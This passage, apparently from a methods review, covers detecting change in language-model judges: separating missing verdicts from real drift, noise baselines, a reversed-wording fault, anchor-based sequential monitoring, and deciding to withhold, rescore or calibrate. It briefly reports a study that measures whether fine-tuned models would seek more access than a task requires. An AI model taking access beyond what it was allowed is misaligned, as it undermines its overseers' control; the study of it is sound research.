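The model failed to rate 8 pairs before fine-tuning and 40 after. On the 356 pairs it rated both times, X won 206 before fine-tuning and 202 after. Fourteen verdicts moved from X to Y and ten moved from Y to X, so 6.7% of verdicts changed. When the laboratory reran the original model, 22 of 388 verdicts changed, or 5.7%. The fine-tuned model therefore changed its verdicts about as often as the original model does by chance.

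Most of the remaining 7 points come from the 36 pairs that the model stopped rating, because X had won 26 of them. The worst-case bounds on the change in X's win rate run from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 3. The laboratory has good evidence that the model rates fewer pairs and no evidence that its preferences changed, but it can't tell how the model would now rate the missing pairs.

Each step can rule out some explanations and leave others open.

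| Result | Ruled out | Still possible |
|---|---|---|
| The difference disappears when one parser reads both sets | Drift as the cause of that difference | A new reply format, or changes in verdicts that cancel out |
| The same pairs fail in both conditions | Changed compliance | Drift or noise |
| Verdicts on the common support match | Drift on those pairs | Drift on the missing pairs |
| Verdicts on the common support differ | Missing verdicts as the full explanation | Noise |
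| The bounds exclude zero | Missing verdicts as the full explanation | Noise |
| Repeating the unchanged condition produces as large a difference | Any need for a cause other than noise | A change too small to detect |

The same parser may read one set of replies less accurately than the other, so the researcher should also compare a sample of replies from each set with the recorded verdicts. Planted pairs in both conditions help detect a model that has begun to answer the question inside the pair.

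### Subtracting ordinary noise

Bellibatlu and colleagues build the repeat run into their measure of sensitivity to wording. Their Judge Sensitivity Score (JSS) is the share of items on which two verdicts agree, and their main result is

$$\Delta\text{JSS} = \text{JSS}_{\text{para}} - \text{JSS}_{\text{rep}}$$

where $\text{JSS}_{\text{para}}$ is the agreement between the two wordings and $\text{JSS}_{\text{rep}}$ is the agreement between identical repeats. A negative value means that rewording changes more verdicts than repetition does.

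Noise can still make a judge look stable after this subtraction, as it did for Claude Haiku 4.5 in the agent harness. On the summary-rating task, Llama 3 8B's ratings matched on every repeat and on 66.8% of items across wordings, a drop of 33.2 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash's ratings matched on 67.0% of repeats and on 61.6% of items across wordings, a drop of 5.4 points. DeepSeek's ratings were less consistent in both tests, but its smaller drop makes it look far less sensitive to wording.

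The reason is easiest to see with two possible answers. Let $p$ be the probability that a judge answers "yes" about an item under the first wording, and $q$ the probability under the second. Two replies to the first wording agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, and replies to different wordings agree with probability $pq+(1-p)(1-q)$. If the repeat agreement is averaged over both wordings, then

$$\Delta\text{JSS} = -(p-q)^2$$

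If a new wording turns a judge's certain "yes" into a certain "no", the loss on that item is 1. If the judge is noisier, so that the same wording moves it from 70% "yes" to 30%, the loss is only 0.16.

If noise pulls every probability towards one half by the same proportion, a judge with repeat agreement $r$ shows only a fraction $2r-1$ of the loss it would show without noise. At 90% repeat agreement, 80% of the loss remains visible, and at 70%, only 40%.

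Real noise may hide more than this, because it probably affects close items most, and a new wording is also most likely to change the verdicts on those items. For Haiku's factuality verdicts in the harness, the formula predicts a 3.6-point loss from rewording, but the measured loss was 1.0 point. With 250 items, some of that gap could be chance.

The 90% cutoff that Bellibatlu and colleagues set for repeat agreement reduces this problem, but it also affects the average loss because it selects results by one of the two numbers used to calculate that loss. Without the cutoff, the average loss falls from 18.1 points to 15.8 on the summary task and rises from 3.4 to 3.9 on the passage-relevance task. A small loss may not be meaningful even if the result passes the cutoff. In 36 of the 87 results that passed, the estimated effect was smaller than the smallest effect the run could reliably detect.

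The same subtraction works for comparing two model versions. The researcher runs each version twice and compares the agreement between versions with the average agreement between two runs of the same version.

### A wording that reversed the answers

Sometimes a model's answers differ between prompts even though neither compliance nor judgment has changed, because the same word means opposite things under the two prompts. An earlier version of *JudgeSense* included a factuality prompt that reversed the meaning of the answers. For example, one prompt might be "Is this statement accurate?" and another "Does this statement contain an error?" A model that consistently judges the statement accurate will answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second, and a script that compares the words will record a disagreement.

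A compliance check would find nothing wrong, because every reply is a valid "yes" or "no". However, Bellibatlu and colleagues report that the prompt inflated disagreement uniformly across judges. Different models are unlikely to be equally unstable, so a uniform increase points to a fault in the test.

A simple calculation shows why the judges would look so similar. Suppose a benchmark has five wordings, one of them reversed, and uses every pair of wordings equally often. The reversed wording appears in four of the ten pairs. If a judge keeps the same opinion on a share $a$ of items, the recorded disagreement is

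$$0.6(1-a) + 0.4a = 0.6 - 0.2a$$

A perfectly stable judge would appear to change its judgment on 40% of items, and one whose judgment changed on 20% of items would appear to do so on 44%. The fault makes every judge look unreliable and hides most of the real differences between judges.

Calculating agreement separately for each pair of wordings would expose the problem. When there are two possible answers, noise alone can't push expected agreement below 50%. If agreement between two wordings is close to zero, the judge is almost certainly following the content, and the researcher has probably coded the answers to one wording backwards. If the raw replies were saved, the researcher can correct the coding and recalculate the results without calling the judge again.

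Bellibatlu and colleagues now check automatically that both wordings in a pair allow the same answers, give those answers the same meaning, use vocabulary from the same task, and aren't near-duplicates. These checks would catch a reversed answer, but they can't prove that two prompts require the same judgment, because the wordings might still imply different standards for calling a statement "accurate".

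### Using anchor items to find out what changed

Researchers can't repeat the old condition if the provider has replaced the model. They can prepare for this by having the judge score a fixed set of anchor items before and after any change.

The human-labelled items in *Who Drifted* are anchors of this kind. Yitao Li uses them to monitor a product that a judge scores continuously. At regular intervals between product items, the judge scores a randomly chosen anchor, so that the operator can tell whether the product has become worse or the judge has changed.

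The method works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. Each bet starts with a fortune of 1, and after each anchor the software multiplies the fortune by

$$e_i = 1 + \lambda_i(\tilde{q}_0 - \tilde{g}_i)$$

Here $\tilde{g}_i$ is the latest gap between the judge's score and the human label, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\tilde{q}_0$ is the average gap before monitoring began. The size of the bet, $\lambda_i$, depends only on earlier results. This bet pays off if the judge has become harsher, and a second bet with the opposite sign pays off if the judge has become more lenient.

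If the judge hasn't changed, the multiplier averages 1, so the bet has no expected profit. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the fortune ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$, however long the monitoring lasts. Five scoring criteria and two directions make ten bets. Keeping the total false-alarm probability to 10% allows 1% for each bet, so a fortune must reach 100 to trigger an alarm. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every observation doesn't limit false alarms in this way. In Li's simulations on one dataset, a repeated test at the 5% level gave a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

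A second set of bets tracks the product's scores. If the anchors trigger an alarm before the product's scores do, or within a set number of items afterwards, the method attributes the drift to the judge. If only the product's scores have triggered an alarm by then, it attributes the drift to the product.

The method wrongly identifies an unchanged judge as the cause at most 10% of the time. This limit doesn't cover the opposite error, where the judge has changed but the method identifies the product as the cause. That error can occur because the judge's lower scores may trigger the product's alarm before the anchors show that the judge has changed.

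### Results with injected judge changes

Li tested the method on two datasets, HelpSteer2 (answers from assistants) and TL;DR (summaries). Each simulated run had 1,200 items, with a change after item 300. In one test, the judge changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient on most criteria. In another, the model stayed the same but received a stricter scoring prompt. The table shows results for runs with 200 anchors, in which the judge scored one anchor after every five product items.

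| Change to the judge | Dataset | Drift attributed to the judge | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient model | HelpSteer2 | 60 of 60 runs | 498 items |
| More lenient model | TL;DR | 50 of 60 runs | 555 items |
| Stricter prompt | HelpSteer2 | 110 of 120 runs | 370 items |
| Stricter prompt | TL;DR | 120 of 120 runs | 205 items |

(The paper's text gives the last result as 240 of 240, but its table contains 120 runs.)

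The stricter prompt is the better test because the product monitor looks only for falling scores. A more lenient judge could hardly have triggered that monitor, so the method had little chance of wrongly identifying the product as the cause. In half of the strict-prompt runs, the product had also become worse, and Li counts "judge" as the correct answer in those runs too. An operator who receives that answer still has to fix the judge and then check the product again.

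The method also needs enough anchors. With 50 anchors, scored once every 20 items, it attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 HelpSteer2 runs in which only the judge had changed.

Another limitation is that Li scored all the items in advance and replayed the stored scores. An unchanged judge therefore always gave an anchor the same score, and the baseline had no error. A live judge's scores can vary between calls, so one pass over the anchors would give a slightly inaccurate baseline. Over a long enough run, even a small error could cause a false alarm. Scoring every anchor several times before monitoring starts would reduce this risk.

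### When the judge can't score an anchor

A content filter prevented the stricter judge from scoring three of the 1,498 HelpSteer2 items and one of the TL;DR items. Li filled these gaps with the scores from before the change. This treats a missing verdict as if the judge hadn't changed, which has almost no effect for four items but would have a large one if many were missing. If the filter blocked 30% of the anchors and the scores on the others fell by 0.10, the average fall would appear to be only 0.07, and if the judge refused every anchor, there would appear to be no change at all.

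Dropping the blocked anchors can cause the opposite error. Suppose a judge scores medical anchors 0.2 above the human labels and matches the labels on all other anchors. If 30% of the anchors are medical, the average gap is 0.06. If the judge starts refusing the medical anchors, dropping them lowers the average gap to 0, and the judge appears to have become harsher although its scores on the other anchors have not changed.

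The operator could distinguish a judge that has become stricter from one that has stopped rating certain subjects by monitoring compliance separately. The software could record 1 when an anchor receives a verdict and 0 when it doesn't, then run the same kind of bet against an acceptable rate, such as 99%. Li did not test this method, but the theorem still applies because the values lie between 0 and 1.

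### Withholding, rescoring or calibrating

Once researchers know that a judge's verdicts have changed, they have to decide whether to keep using it. Zhang and Yang propose a test for this decision, based on 14,882 calls to old and new versions of several judges. The test uses 48 research proposals as frozen anchors. Twelve have no known defect, 12 have known flaws, and 24 are ordinary. The test consists of three questions, answered in order.

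| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Can the new judge still tell proposals apart? | More than half of its scores are the same, or its average scores for sound and flawed proposals are less than 0.30 standard deviations apart | Withhold it |
| Does it rank proposals differently? | The two versions agree with each other less than either agrees with itself | Rescore everything, or keep the old judge |
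| Has only the general level of its scores moved? | More than 10% of accept-or-reject decisions differ | Calibrate the scores |

Calibration means using the anchors to work out a rule that converts old scores into new ones. This can correct for a judge that has become uniformly stricter, but not for one that now ranks proposals differently. Two proposals with the same old score may now deserve different ones, and the old score contains no information about which should be higher.

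Mistral-Small 3.2, which gave 93% of proposals the same score, fails the first question. The prompt was part of the problem, because the share of anchors with the most common score fell from 90% to 65% when Zhang and Yang reworded it. A researcher could try another prompt before rejecting the model, but would have to test it with the new prompt from the beginning.

Detecting a change in judgment requires a baseline from repeated runs of the same model. When Zhang and Yang replaced Qwen 3.5 with Qwen 3.6, 37% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. When each version scored the same proposals twice, 24% and 29% changed between runs. Most of the turnover would therefore have happened without the upgrade.

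### Real drift with every verdict present

Zhang and Yang's comparison of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 is a clear case of changed judgment. Each model scored the 48 anchors three times, and all 288 replies contained a readable score. The average score fell from 5.96 with GPT-5.4 to 5.25 with GPT-5.5. On a larger set of 220 proposals, all 660 replies were readable, and the newer model was stricter by 0.73 standard deviations. Because no scores were missing, a change in compliance can't explain the difference.

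Anchors can also understate a problem. The models disagreed about whether to accept a proposal on 12.5% of the anchors but 32.7% of the larger set.

Zhang and Yang conclude that calibration is the right response to this change, and it reduced the disagreement on the larger set to 19.1%. But the answer to their own second question seems to favor rescoring, because the rank correlation between the two models on the anchors was 0.85, while repeated scoring by the same model gave 0.89 and 0.92. They applied only the thresholds for the first and third questions when they tested the procedure on this pair. The difference in correlation is small, but the models still disagreed about almost a fifth of the proposals after calibration, so rescoring would be safer for anyone who can afford it.

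Real drift can occur because a judge scores the same flaws differently or because it identifies different flaws. Zhang and Yang had another model compare the written reasons for the two scores when a score changed by at least one point. It classified the assessments as essentially the same in 46% of cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. Zhang and Yang did not check these labels against human ones, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

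Researchers should first check whether the judge returned a score, which none of the three questions covers. In an early run, the length limit cut off 18 of 202 replies from Qwen 3.5, so Zhang and Yang raised the limit. If they had counted these replies as low scores instead, Qwen 3.5, the older version, would have looked stricter than it was.

### Classifiers that label every reply

Even when every reply has a label, some replies may not answer the question. Jerry Kaplan found this problem in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, which measures how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour. He fine-tuned two models on medical advice, varying the share of harmful answers in the training data, and then asked questions such as whether the model would take more access than its task required. Another model classified each reply as seeking the extra access,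 declining it or hedging.

In some replies, the model misunderstood the question, for example by discussing the user's situation instead of its own choice. The classifier had no category for these replies, so it assigned them to one of the others. Kaplan and an AI assistant checked a sample of its labels and agreed with 96% of them where the reply took a clear position, but that figure does not cover replies that took no clear position.

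Kaplan then repeated the analysis without the replies that took no position. The main results hardly changed, but three weaker ones, including an apparent 6-point effect of risky financial advice on Qwen3.5-9B, were no longer distinguishable from zero. Researchers who use a model to classify pair ratings can avoid this problem by including a "did not rate the pair" category from the start and testing whether the classifier uses it.

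The study also checked for noise by having every version of a model answer each question twice. Across 40 versions and settings, the difference between the two sets of answers about self-interest was statistically significant in two cases, the number expected by chance at the 5% level.

A finding of no change applies only to the settings tested. When Qwen reasoned before answering, a version trained on 75% harmful advice stayed within 3 percentage points of one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, the same model was 30 points less likely to give the acceptable answer. A researcher who compares an old judge with reasoning on to a new one with reasoning off could mistake the effect of this setting for the effect of an update.

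### Willingness to rate as a separate result

A change in which pairs a model will rate may be a more important finding than a change in its opinions, although this report has so far treated missing verdicts as a problem to remove before studying those opinions. If a model used to compare religions and declines to do so after fine-tuning, users would notice the change, whatever happened to its other ratings. GPT-4 changed in this way when it went from answering nearly all of a set of opinion questions to answering fewer than a quarter of them.

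Kaplan handles a similar problem by reporting unanswered questions beside the main score. In one test, Qwen3.5-9B received 100 medical exchanges before each question. When all the advice in them was harmful, its answers about self-interest differed by less than one percentage point from its answers after correct advice. But it left 55 of 790 questions across the whole test unanswered, compared with none after correct advice. Counting these as bad answers would have falsely shown a change of about 7 points in its behaviour, and dropping them without reporting the number would have hidden the increase in unanswered questions.

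Qwen, however, had run out of tokens while reasoning about those questions rather than declining them. Researchers should therefore separate the reasons for missing verdicts before they describe a model as less willing to rate. A written refusal is evidence of unwillingness. A reply that reaches the length limit suggests the model had trouble finishing, and a block by the provider's filter may be unrelated to the model's own behaviour. If the model refuses under one wording and rates the same pair under another, the wording is probably part of the cause.

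A judge's willingness to choose can also depend on its judgment of the answers. It may decline because it thinks both answers are dangerous, or because it can't see a difference between them. Its refusal then contains some information about the pair, and no calculation can completely separate compliance from judgment. Researchers can look for a connection by checking the judge's earlier ratings of the pairs it later declined. In the example with 400 pairs, X had won 72% of the pairs that the model stopped rating and 58% of those it continued to rate. With only 36 pairs in the first group, that difference could be chance, but a larger one would suggest that the model had become reluctant to choose X.

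The clearest way to report such a study is to give two results. The laboratory could first report that the fine-tuned model gave no verdict on 36 pairs the original model had rated, listing how many were refusals, and that it rated four pairs the original had not. It could then report that 24 verdicts changed among the 356 pairs both models rated, about as many as changed in a repeat run of the original model. The laboratory should choose its main result before collecting the data, because testing both and emphasising whichever changed would make a chance finding more likely.
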